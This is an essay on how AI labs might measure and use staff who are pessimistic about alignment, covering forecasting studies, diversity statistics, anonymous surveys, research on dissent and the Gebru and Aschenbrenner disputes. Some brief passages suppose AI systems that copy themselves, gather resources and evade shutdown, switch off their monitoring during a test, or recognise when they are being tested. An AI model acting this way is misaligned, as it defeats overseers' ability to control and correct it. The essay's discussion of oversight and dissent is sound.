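The Forecasting Research Institute used the same method to look for the sources of disagreement. It ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle the matter. Over eight weeks, participants debated in an online forum and on video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's views. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, and the organisers collected forecasts on the most promising.

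The table gives the median answers to four of the questions. All the questions are about what will happen by 2030, and "risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk if it happens / if not: concerned | Risk if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
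| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The concerned and sceptical camps disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing, but learning the answer would not have changed the typical risk estimate in either camp. Both camps gave the same chance of a theoretical solution to alignment, but such a solution would have removed most of the concerned camp's worry and made no difference to the typical sceptic. A lab that looked only for questions on which its staff's forecasts differed would have kept the testing question and dropped the more revealing question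 about alignment.

The question about evaluators was one of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would have taken a real demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would have been somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Still, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the concerned group's median forecast for when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

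More discussion is unlikely to make such differences disappear. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet their median estimates, which started at 0.1% and 25%, barely converged. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. This is some reason to think a survey of lab staff would pick up lasting disagreements and not just misunderstandings, though the study was small and its participants were chosen because they disagreed.

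A lab could not simply reuse these questions, which date from the months after GPT-4 came out. The dispute inside a lab is more likely to be among people who all take the risk seriously but disagree about whether the lab's plan will work than between people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 20%. The lab's moderates and pessimists would have to write their own questions together.

Surveyors should also find out how much staff rely on each other's opinions. If ten people at a lab all defer to the same senior scientist, their answers contain much less information than ten independent judgements. Among the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah. Surveyors could ask staff what they would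 say if they ignored their colleagues' views, although few people can do that reliably.

### Three teams with the same average

Once a lab has the answers, it needs a way to describe how much they differ. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, argue that research on diversity at work has produced confusing results partly because researchers use one word for three different things:

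- Separation is how far apart people's positions are on a single scale, such as their attitude to a policy. It is greatest when half the group is at each end.
- Variety is how widely people are spread across different categories, such as professions. It is greatest when everyone is in a different one.
- Disparity is how unequally a group shares something valuable, such as pay, prestige or authority over decisions. It is greatest when one person has all of it.

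Theorists usually expect separation to cause conflict and distrust, variety to improve decisions, and disparity to discourage people from speaking up. So a lab that hires pessimists to improve its decisions mainly wants variety, and might want to limit the separation that comes with it.

The usual measure of separation is the standard deviation, which shows how far people typically are from the group's average:

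Standard deviation = √(Σ(x − mean)² / n)

Here x is each person's answer, n is the number of people, and Σ means adding up over the whole group. For variety, researchers often use the Blau index:

Blau index = 1 − Σp²

where p is the share of the group in each category. It is the chance that two random draws from the group produce people from different categories, if the same person can come up twice.

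The example below uses three invented teams of ten, each with an average risk estimate of 14%. The Blau index is calculated by grouping the estimates into three bands: below 10%, from 10% to 50%, and above 50%.

| Team | Risk estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Blau index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people at 14% | 14% | 0 points | 0 |
| B | Nine at 5%, one at 95% | 14% | 27 points | 0.18 |
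| C | Five at 4%, five at 24% | 14% | 10 points | 0.5 |

In Team B, nine people are 9 points below the average and one is 81 points above it, so the standard deviation is √((9 × 9² + 81²) / 10) = 27. The Blau index is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

If a lab published only the average, the three teams would look identical. The two measures of diversity distinguish the teams but rank B and C in opposite orders. The standard deviation is higher for B because it depends on the distance between estimates, and one person's estimate is very far from everyone else's. The Blau index is higher for C because it depends only on how evenly people are spread across the bands. It would still be 0.18 for B if the pessimist had said 51% instead of 95%. Kader describes a similar split among students comparing sets of blocks. Half of them chose one set because no two of its blocks had the same length, although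 the other set had the larger standard deviation.

One weakness of this method is that the result depends on how the bands are chosen. If the lowest band ended at 25% instead of 10%, everyone in Team C would fall into it and the team's Blau index would drop from 0.5 to 0, while Team B's would stay at 0.18. Harrison and Klein also intend the index for categories with no natural order, but risk estimates have one.

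The index works better when applied to people's reasons. Suppose ten people all doubt the lab's plan. If they all expect the same step to fail, the index for their reasons is 0, but if they split evenly among five steps, it is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8. The second group would probably notice more kinds of problems, even if both groups gave the plan the same chance of working.

The standard deviation has its own weakness when estimates are low. It treats the gap between 0.1% and 5% as slightly smaller than the gap between 20% and 25%, although 5% is fifty times 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for their main measures partly because small changes near zero can matter a lot. Neither measure shows whether a team contains any alignment pessimists, since all ten people in Team C might expect the plan to work. A lab should therefore also report the share of staff who give the plan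 less than an even chance.

### Counting influence

So far every member of Team B has counted equally. If the pessimist has little say in decisions, a standard deviation of 27 points exaggerates the range of opinion that affects what the team does. A lab can correct for this by weighting each answer by the person's decision weight:

Weighted standard deviation = √(Σw(x − m)²)

Here w is each person's share of the influence over a decision, and m is the weighted average, Σwx. When all ten members have equal influence, the weighted standard deviation is still 27 points. If the pessimist has only 1% of the influence and the other nine have 11% each, the weighted average falls from 14% to 5.9%. The weighted standard deviation falls to about 9 points, so measured disagreement drops by two-thirds even though nobody has left or changed their mind.

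A measure of disparity alone would not reveal this. The measure that Harrison and Klein recommend divides the standard deviation of the weights by their average. Nine of Team B's ten members share the influence equally, so the team scores only 0.3, when the highest possible score for ten people is 3. The score would be just as low if the excluded person were an optimist. The weighted standard deviation is more useful here because it accounts for both people's influence and their beliefs.

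Decision weights are much harder to establish than beliefs. A lab could go through its last twenty release decisions and record who had a vote, who could delay the release and whose objections the final document addressed. The records would miss informal influence, such as a private conversation with the chief executive. The weights also vary between decisions, since someone may design a safety test but have no say in what happens after a model fails it. A lab could reasonably calculate the figure for one kind of decision at a time and treat it as a rough estimate.

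### Where the figures go wrong

According to *Organizations and Survey Research*, the average response rate in published surveys of organisations is below 50% and falling, and it varies with people's rank. Missing answers distort a group's diversity score as well as its average, so *Assessing the impact of nonresponse on work group diversity effects* (Allen, Stanley and colleagues, 2007) used computer simulations to study the consequences.

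Missing answers distort the measured diversity most when that diversity comes from one person. One missing answer hardly matters in Team C. In Team B, the standard deviation rises from 27 to 28 points if one of the nine optimists skips the survey, but it falls to 0 if the pessimist does, making the team look unanimous. At a response rate of 50%, the pessimist's answer has an even chance of being missing if people skip the survey at random, and a greater chance if pessimists are more likely to skip it.

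Pessimists may well be more likely to skip a staff survey on AI risk, because colleagues could guess who they are. In a team of ten, a single answer putting the chance of catastrophe at 95% almost identifies the respondent, even with names removed. Someone who expects to be recognised may say 30% instead.

Staff may also give the answers they think management wants, which could bias the results in either direction. At a lab whose chief executive has called for slower development, people may feel free to say that the race is dangerous but not that the company's own alignment plan is bad. If the lab then announces that it values pessimists, ambitious people may exaggerate their doubts. Researchers therefore can't correct the figures by assuming that staff always understate their worries.

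A survey of current employees leaves out everyone who has already left. If a lab hired ten pessimists and lost 30% of those remaining each year, a survey after three years would find only three or four. A lab that hired four and kept them all could get the same result, so the survey would not show whether a lab loses its pessimists or hires few to begin with.

### Getting honest answers

Randomised response, a technique Stanley Warner first published in 1965, lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. In a simple form, each employee privately flips a coin before answering the question "Do you expect the company's alignment plan to fail?" Employees who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and the rest answer truthfully. A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether the employee was answering truthfully or had got heads.

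The surveyor can still estimate the total. If all 200 employees take part, about 100 will say yes because of the coin. Suppose 116 say yes. The other 16 must have come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so about 16% of the staff are pessimists. In general:

Share of pessimists = 2 × share who say yes − 1

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. Because the coins won't split exactly evenly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 29%. The same result would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points in a company of 1,000, but almost useless in a team of ten.

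This version also protects only people who say yes, since anyone who says no must have flipped tails and believe in the plan. That answer could be embarrassing at a lab that rewards pessimism. Rolling a die can protect both groups if people say yes on a one, say no on a six and answer truthfully otherwise. The method still depends on people following the rules, and some who distrust their employer will say no whatever they roll.

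Employees might trust the survey more if an outside surveyor, such as a university department or a forecasting group, ran it. The surveyor would keep the individual answers, and the contract would bar the company from seeing them. The contract should also commit the company, before the results are known, to publishing the agreed figures. Otherwise, managers could withhold an awkward result.

The surveyor would need to release figures only for groups above a minimum size, perhaps 50 people. Ten is too few, because anyone who knew that Team B's average was 14% and its standard deviation was 27 points could work out that one member was extremely pessimistic. The surveyor must also check that nobody can work out an individual's answer by comparing results. If it published averages for a department of 60 and for 59 of the same people, a reader could calculate the missing person's answer.

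The groups that make most of the important decisions are too small to survey anonymously. A company-wide survey could show that 15% of staff expect the company's alignment plan to fail, even if none of them sits on the committee that approves releases. For the committee, the surveyor might have to interview members in confidence and tell the board only whether anyone expected the plan to fail and why, though even that might identify someone.

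To find out why pessimists are scarce, the surveyor could ask everyone the same questions when they join and when they leave, and store the answers under a code that the company can't connect to a name. The answers would show how many pessimists the lab hires and whether they leave sooner than other people, and matching answers by code could show whether people change their views after joining. Departing employees may be franker than those who stay, though some will hold back because they want a good reference or still own shares in the company.

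### The audit that Harvard refused

In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to make Harvard measure its viewpoint diversity under threat of losing federal money. In a letter quoted by The UnPopulist, the administration told Harvard to hire an outside body to audit students, faculty, staff and leaders by August. The government had to be satisfied with the auditor's competence and good faith, and each department had to be "individually viewpoint diverse". Departments that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new faculty to supply the missing diversity.

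Harvard refused three days later, arguing through its lawyers that the demands violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Harvard, 2025). In *The Promise of American Higher Education*, the university's president acknowledged that some of the demands were aimed at antisemitism, but objected that most amounted to direct government regulation of Harvard's "intellectual conditions". An opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, called the audit "Orwellian" and warned that officials could use it to impose their views on universities for generations.

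Some people who want more viewpoint diversity in universities also opposed the demands. John Tomasi leads Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that campaigns for such diversity. In *Harvard showed a spine. Now comes the hard part*, Tomasi (2025) praised Harvard's refusal and described the demands, including the "ideological audits", as an attempt at direct political control.

The government then cancelled research grants, and Harvard sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered the administration to restore nearly $2.7 billion in funding. The administration was still fighting that order in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that its lawyer told a sceptical panel of appeal judges that there is "no First Amendment right to money" and that the dispute belonged in a court that handles government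 contracts. The courts have been deciding whether the government may withdraw money, which leaves open how to judge fairly whether a department is diverse enough.

A regulator that ordered American labs to employ a certain share of pessimists could expect objections much like Harvard's. The government would be choosing which beliefs count, and the labs would have a strong reason to report beliefs that met the requirement. A lab that surveyed its own staff voluntarily would be in a very different legal position, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

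Voluntary targets can distort the answers too. Suppose a lab required every team to have a standard deviation of at least 20 percentage points. Team A, where everyone says 14%, could meet the target if one member switched to 95%, which would raise the standard deviation from 0 to 24. The team's manager would have an incentive to accept that answer without asking whether it was sincere. Staff who knew that the results affected hiring might also answer strategically or refuse to take part.

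A lab that deliberately recruits pessimists needs a way to measure whether it has enough. It could use their share of all staff and set no quotas for individual teams, so that no manager's results depended on what a few identifiable people said they believed.

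## Whether genuine dissenters improve group decisions

A lab has little reason to count its pessimists unless their presence improves its decisions. Psychologists have tested how dissent affects small groups, mostly in experiments lasting an hour or two, and it usually helped. But when management researchers surveyed real teams about how often they disagreed and how well they performed, the teams that disagreed more usually did not perform better.

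### Genuine dissenters and devil's advocates

The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Companies like the technique because it gives them objections without the ill feeling that a real opponent can cause. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that it worked as well as real dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments she ran to test this.

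In the earlier study, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation for the victim's pain and suffering from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from a trial run that people would favour a low sum. The messages participants seemed to receive from each other were scripted. Some participants saw everyone agree with them. Others saw one person argue for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

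Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. If the same happened at a lab, appointing a devil's advocate to attack the safety plan could leave staff more confident in it without improving it.

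The later experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if the group knew what that person really believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenter typed the same objections in every version. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown, was known to be the opposite, or was known to match the objections. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to agree with the objections had no more effect than the other devil's advocates.

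This result should worry a lab that hires someone for their pessimism, because colleagues who know the reason for the hire may treat sincere objections as part of the job. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind. A formal role may make objections harder to ignore, as with a published review, but it could also make them less thought-provoking. A lab could try to avoid this tradeoff by making the pessimist an ordinary reviewer with the same powers as the others.

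Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right decision. Using one script also removed any advantage real dissenters might gain from knowing the subject better, or devil's advocates from choosing their own arguments. A devil's advocate may still be better than no objection. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) summarises a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

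*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether groups look mainly for information that supports the option they prefer. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, in groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to prevent one-sided searching than a devil's advocate did, apparently in part because it made the groups less confident. The 67 groups were divided among four conditions, so each had only about 17.

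The two methods may also work together. In a 2009 experiment, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups put less money into the losing alternative when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. A lab with a pessimist on a committee might therefore still gain from asking someone else to argue the pessimist's side.

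### When no one has all the facts

Some of the best evidence on whether dissent leads to correct decisions comes from a task called a hidden profile. The experimenter gives each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. All the facts together show that one option is best, but each member's own share points to a worse one. The group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know.

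The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups are bad at pooling facts their members hold separately. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best option, but when the facts were divided among members, only 18% did. Part of the reason is that when everyone knows a fact, more people might mention it. People also tend to bring up and repeat facts that support the option they already prefer.

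Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to improve group decisions, but groups designed to split into two camps chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. However, they had tried to create the disagreement by giving people different facts, and people did not always draw the intended conclusions. According to a later analysis, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the planned mix of opinions.

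Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues fixed this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) by asking people for their opinions before forming the groups. They had 447 students play members of an airline's hiring committee choosing one of four pilots. Each pilot had ten attributes, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but each member saw only six of each pilot's attributes, selected to make C look worse than the others.

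| | All ten attributes | The six each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| Candidates A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

Every member saw the same four good attributes of each of A, B and D, while the six bad ones were split among the three members. For C, all the members saw the three bad attributes and one good one, while the other six good ones were split among them. In a trial run, 87% of people with the full list chose C, but only 11% of people with a partial list did.

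The students memorised their lists, handed them in and wrote down their choices. The researchers then put the students in groups of three. They required a unanimous decision, set no time limit and told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best. Groups that chose correctly could win music vouchers. The researchers discarded 14 groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135.

| Members' views before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
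|---|---|---|
| All three had the full list of facts | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all three were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one of them was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody started with the right answer, so these groups could not have succeeded by giving in to a member who was right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no facts and stopped talking once they found that they all preferred the same candidate.

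The benefit was much larger when the dissenter was right. A dissenter who favored C could not prove the case alone, because any single member's list made C look mediocre. But the dissenter kept the group talking about C, and the other members then remembered good things about C that appeared only on their own lists.

The evidence that dissenters who were wrong improved decisions is weaker than the evidence for dissenters who were right. Only two of the 28 groups that agreed chose correctly, and if one more had, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The improvement of 19 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35. The jump to 62% is much bigger, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to prefer C. Students who saw C's merits despite a misleading list may have been better at the task in other ways.

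A pessimist who is wrong about superintelligence might still help a lab by making its release committee go through the evidence more carefully. But being wrong was a handicap in the experiment, since 74% of the groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong chose a bad pilot.

Brodbeck and colleagues (2020) compared groups of four, with 12 groups in each condition, and found that dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives on a problem. That fits the earlier findings, but groups that see more perspectives may not make better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made the same criticism of much of the earlier research, which had found that groups with dissent were less overconfident and less likely to underestimate risks but often had not tested whether those groups made better decisions.

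### What conflict does to real teams

Researchers who study real teams usually ask members how much they disagree and compare the answers with the team's performance. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. They typically measure task conflict by asking how often people in the group disagree about the work, and relationship conflict with questions such as "How much anger is present in your work group?"

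In the 1990s many researchers came to think that task conflict could help a team and relationship conflict would harm it, and management textbooks repeated the idea. De Dreu and Weingart tested it with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with a negative number meaning that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse. Two larger meta-analyses followed, *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) and *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026).

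| Meta-analysis | Size | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| De Wit and colleagues | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

None of the three supports the textbook claim that task conflict usually helps. The newest correlation between task conflict and team performance is −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so task conflict goes with worse performance in many settings and better performance in some.

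Two other kinds of conflict were more negatively correlated with performance. The correlation was −0.33 for arguments about how to organise the work, such as who should do what, and −0.38 for struggles over status within the team, although the second figure comes from few studies. A pessimist at a lab might easily set off both. Saying that a safety test is flawed is a disagreement about the task. But if the pessimist also asks for another team's computing time to run a better test, or for the power to delay a release until that test is finished, colleagues may start to argue about procedure and rank.

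These correlations don't prove that conflict makes teams perform badly. Every study that De Dreu and Weingart included measured conflict instead of creating it, and a team that is already failing has more to argue about. People may also remember more conflict when they think their team has done badly. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation with task conflict was somewhat more negative in studies with weaker designs, where team members rated their own performance or researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time.

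The wording of the questions also matters. Studies with questions about debates and discussions of the work found better results than studies with questions about "conflict" and "disagreements" in general. People may report a lot of conflict because the atmosphere was bad, or a lot of debate because the meeting was good.

Task conflict does more damage when it comes with personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict had a correlation of −0.10 with performance in studies where it was weakly linked to personal friction, and −0.35 in studies where the link was strong. The later meta-analyses found the same pattern. A lab that hires a pessimist should therefore care whether the person can say a plan will fail without making its author feel attacked, and whether the author can listen to the criticism.

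The evidence is less consistent on which teams can benefit. De Wit and colleagues found better results for task conflict among top managers, and in studies that measured financial results or decision quality instead of overall performance, which would be encouraging for a lab that wanted a pessimist on its release committee. But Yuan and colleagues, with more than twice as many samples, found no noticeable difference for top managers, and found that task conflict did not significantly improve any measure of performance. In their data, task conflict was associated with the worst results in routine production and service work, whereas De Dreu and Weingart had found that it did the least harm in routine work.

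Members of teams with more conflict also tend to be less satisfied. In the 2003 meta-analysis, satisfaction had a correlation of −0.32 with task conflict and −0.54 with relationship conflict. Dissatisfied people are more likely to quit, and at a lab the least satisfied may be those who keep losing arguments. A lab could therefore lose its pessimists faster if it puts them where they disagree with colleagues most often.

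The surveys and the experiments may both be right, because they measure different things. The students choosing a pilot disagreed for half an hour about a stranger, had no history with each other and went home afterwards. Survey respondents described months or years of disagreement with people whose cooperation they needed. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a little conflict makes people think harder, but intense conflict uses up the attention they need for the task. They cite an experiment in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and creative, while those who expected a cooperative one did not.

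### Letting dissenters take part

Carsten De Dreu, who co-wrote the discouraging meta-analysis of 2003, had published more hopeful results with Michael West in 2001. They surveyed self-managed teams in one study and teams drawn from several departments in another. In both, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if members participated heavily in decisions. The surveys can't establish whether dissent and participation came before the innovation, since innovative teams might invite both. Still, the result suggests that a pessimist with almost no say in decisions will add little, however good their objections are.

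Wikipedia offers evidence from a much larger group of people who often distrust each other's opinions. In a 2019 analysis of millions of edits, Feng Shi and colleagues estimated editors' politics from how much each contributed to articles on conservative and liberal subjects, and compared these estimates with a survey of editors. Articles edited by a balance of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than articles whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science.

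The mixed groups debated longer on the articles' discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Those rules require editors to cite sources and describe disputes neutrally, so an editor can win an argument without persuading opponents to change their politics. A lab could imitate this by agreeing in advance on what evidence a safety claim needs. Optimists and pessimists could then settle whether a test meets that standard, even if they never agree about superintelligence.

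But editors choose which articles to work on, so better articles may attract a wider range of people. A Wikipedia article can also stay unfinished for years while people argue about it, but a lab has to decide whether to release a model.

### One dissenter or several

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one person who challenges it frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. The classic evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the accomplices about a third of the time, but far less often when one accomplice disagreed with the others.

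This suggests that a single pessimist could be useful at a lab full of moderates, because colleagues with private doubts about a safety test might mention them once somebody else had objected. It also suggests a reason to hire two, since a lone pessimist is in the same position as Asch's participants and would find it easier to hold out with an ally.

The hidden-profile experiment directly compared groups in which one of the three members disagreed with the other two and groups in which all three preferred different candidates. The best candidate won in 44% of the groups with a lone dissenter and 43% of those with three different views. Three-way disagreement brought out slightly more of the facts (74% instead of 67%), but this did not lead to better choices.

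An earlier experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe, had very different results. Groups with a lone dissenter found the best option 5% of the time, and groups with three different views found it 50% of the time. That comparison was unfair because there were only three options, so every three-way split included someone who favoured the right one. But the facts in that experiment also pointed less clearly to the best option, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that groups may need more discussion when the evidence is less clear. If so, one dissenter may be enough to help a group catch a plain mistake but not to help it make a hard judgement.

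The experiment used groups of three, so a lone dissenter made up a third of the group. One pessimist on a committee of twelve would have more people to persuade, and the experiment does not show how well that person would do.

People who want a target for the share of dissenters sometimes cite a much larger figure, about a quarter, from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018). Ten online groups of 20 to 30 people played a game in which pairs earned money by choosing the same name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added accomplices who always used a different one. Most people kept the old name when accomplices made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most or all of the group switched when the share was a quarter or more.

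Players in the experiment switched names because they were paid to match their partners, not because either name was better. The result is therefore more relevant to habits that people follow because everyone else does, such as whether researchers at a lab normally report the tests their model failed. Changing a habit like that might take many people who refuse to follow it. A release committee, however, can act on one person's objection without anyone else becoming a pessimist, so the experiment does not imply that a quarter of a lab's staff must be pessimists.

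If one dissenter per decision is enough, the number a lab needs depends on how it assigns them. Suppose that a lab picks committees of five at random from its staff. The chance that a committee includes at least one pessimist is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)⁵

where s is the pessimists' share of the staff. At 20% of staff, about 67% of committees would have a pessimist, and 26% would have two or more. At 1.8%, the share in the earlier example of self-selection, only about 9% would have one. But 1.8% of 1,000 researchers is 18 people, which is enough to put one on each of 18 committees if the lab does it deliberately. Moving pessimists into the right meetings could therefore help sooner than hiring more of them, provided that the lab knows who they are and they agree to serve.

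### From choosing a pilot to releasing a model

Some decisions at a lab closely resemble the pilot task. Before a release, one engineer may know that a monitoring system missed an attack, an evaluator may know that the model seemed to recognise a test, and someone in security may know that a safeguard is late. Each problem might look tolerable alone. A committee that already agrees on the release could approve it before anyone has considered all three together. A dissenter could prevent that by prolonging the meeting, even with a poor argument.

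The hidden-profile experiments give more support for putting a pessimist on a release committee than for expecting one to resolve the dispute over whether present methods will work on superintelligence. Optimists and pessimists at a lab have mostly read the same papers and seen the same results, but they disagree about what those results imply. Pooling facts won't settle that dispute, because the decisive facts don't exist yet.

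Even on a release committee, a pessimist would probably have less influence than the dissenters in the experiment. When a dissenter favoured the right pilot, the group chose that pilot 62% of the time. The hypothetical pessimist in the earlier model was worth hiring at a 15% chance of being heeded. But the researchers required unanimity, which gave every student a veto. They also told the groups that a clearly best answer existed, and offered a prize for finding it but none for finishing early. At a lab, the majority can usually overrule a pessimist, delay costs money, and nobody can promise that more discussion will produce an answer.

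Working with a dissenter is also likely to get harder over time, and the students never had to hear the same objection again the next week. In studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that personal friction was more strongly linked to poor performance as time passed. A pessimist who also makes small predictions, such as which safeguard will fail a test next month, gives colleagues some way to judge whether the larger warnings deserve attention.

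A lab could test whether pessimists help with ordinary reviews by planting serious flaws in a series of safety reports, giving each report to a small review group, and randomly assigning each group either a pessimist or an equally skilled optimist. It would need about 60 reviews with a pessimist and 60 with an optimist to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 7% and 26%. The lab could also record how long each review took and how willing the members were to work together again, since the surveys suggest that the drawbacks of dissent build up over months.

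## Dismissals and disputes over confidential information

A pessimist on a release committee has to see test results, security reports and plans for unreleased models. Managers may fear that someone who expects disaster will leak these to a journalist or campaign group, while pessimists may fear that a lab will use its secrecy rules to get rid of its critics. Disputes at Google and OpenAI have given both sides some reason to worry, although the two sides still disagree about what happened in most of them.

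### Leaks, whistleblowing and permitted conversations

Arguments about secrecy at the labs often run together four different acts.

| Act | Example | What the lab can usually do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure | An engineer sends a reporter the design of an unreleased model | Dismiss the engineer, and perhaps sue |
| Legally protected whistleblowing | A safety researcher reports a grave danger to California's attorney general | Nothing, even if the report contains secrets |
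| Authorised exchange | An employee gives an outside evaluator test logs under an agreement | Set the limits of the exchange, and change them |
| Public opinion without secrets | An employee writes that present alignment methods will probably fail | Depends on the contract and on local law |

Sharing the same information can fall under several of these headings. If a model switched off its monitoring during a test, telling a reporter would be a leak, telling the attorney general might be whistleblowing, and telling METR might be part of someone's job. The recipient and the permission matter as much as the content. Permission is often informal, so people may remember it differently once a dispute begins.

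### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a team at Google that studied the harms of AI. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper warning that large language models could reproduce prejudice and mislead readers. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked for an explanation and said she would discuss a date for leaving if she did not get one. She also emailed colleagues to complain about how Google treated women and minorities.

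Google told Timnit Gebru in December 2020 that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that an email she had sent was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said a paper she had co-written arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant research. Her supporters answered that Google often approved papers at short notice.

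Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Gebru had been treated. If so, the files could have been both company secrets and evidence for a discrimination complaint.

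Google alleged that Mitchell had breached security, but it did not accuse Gebru of leaking. Its dispute with Gebru was about whether she could publish research and how she had criticised the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in a team of idealists, some of its members speak out, and the company then breaks up the team. It calls events at Google a slightly different version. Google kept an ethics group but put it under a new executive.

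### Aschenbrenner and the exit agreements of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

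Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself, a limitation Mowshowitz acknowledged in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for sensitive material and that colleagues often sought outside comments this way. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company was really punishing him for a memo in which he told board members that its protection against foreign spies was inadequate. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

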